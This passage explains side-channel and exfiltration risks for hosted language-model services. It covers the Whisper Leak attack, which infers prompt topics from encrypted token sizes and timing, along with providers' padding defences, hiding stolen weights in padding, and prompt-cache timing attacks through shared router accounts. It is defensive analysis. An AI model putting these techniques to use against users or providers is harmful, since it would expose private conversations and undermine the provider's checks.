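Filters can remove passwords and keys from prompts before they leave the customer's systems, because many of these secrets have a recognisable format. A contract has no such format, and the firm can't remove the text it wants summarised. The firm could put its own canary credentials in some prompts and treat any use of them as a break-in. With only a few canaries, it would learn of a theft only if the thief tried one.

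### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic

The people who took Dragos's secrets got them from places where the prompts were already decrypted, so they didn't need to break the encryption between companies. On 30 November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that current encryption standards were not practically broken. TLS therefore still hides the words of a prompt from anyone who can only watch the network, but the size and timing of the messages can reveal the subject of a conversation.

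Many services stream an answer to the customer one piece at a time as the model writes it. Encryption usually adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece, so a longer word produces a larger packet. If the addition is 22 bytes, the start of an answer might look like this:

| Piece of the answer | Characters, including the space | Size after encryption |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 3 | 25 bytes |
| " tenant" | 7 | 29 bytes |
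| " terminates" | 11 | 33 bytes |

An eavesdropper can subtract 22 from each size to get the lengths of the words. Thousands of words have six letters, so the lengths aren't enough to read the sentence directly. But answers about the same subject tend to share words and phrases, which produces similar patterns of sizes and delays that a program can learn to recognise.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that identifies the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the model's encrypted answer. They mixed 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal with 11,716 unrelated questions, sent them to 28 models, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic to pick out the money laundering questions. For many models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure of precision and recall where 100% means perfect separation.

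As with classifiers that look for distillation, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when the subject is rare. The Microsoft researchers therefore estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For many of the models, a classifier set strictly enough to raise no false alarms would still find 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering.

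These estimates are extrapolated from a limited set of questions, and ordinary conversations are more varied than those questions. The attacker also has to choose a subject in advance, train a classifier for it and watch the victim's traffic. A government or an internet provider could do this. For someone asking about a banned political movement, even a 5% chance of exposure may be serious.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI changed their services in response. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text of varying length, which the customer's software ignores, to each piece of a streamed answer. Microsoft also tested sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. A program that doesn't need to show the answer as it is generated can turn streaming off. Someone watching the law firm's traffic would then learn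 only the total length of its overnight summaries and how long they took.

A thief who controls the server could hide stolen model weights in random padding, because nobody expects the padding to make sense. A provider that checks answers by recomputing them would also need to generate the padding from a recorded seed and check it the same way.

Another customer can also use response times to learn what a prompt says, without watching the network. A provider answers faster when it can reuse cached results from a recent prompt with the same opening. Most providers now keep each account's cache separate so that one customer can't test guesses about another's prompts. But a router may send all its customers' requests through one account, so the provider treats them as one customer. Researchers have shown that this happened with OpenRouter. The attacker has to guess the opening text exactly,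 so a standard form that many firms use is at more risk than a contract with unusual wording.
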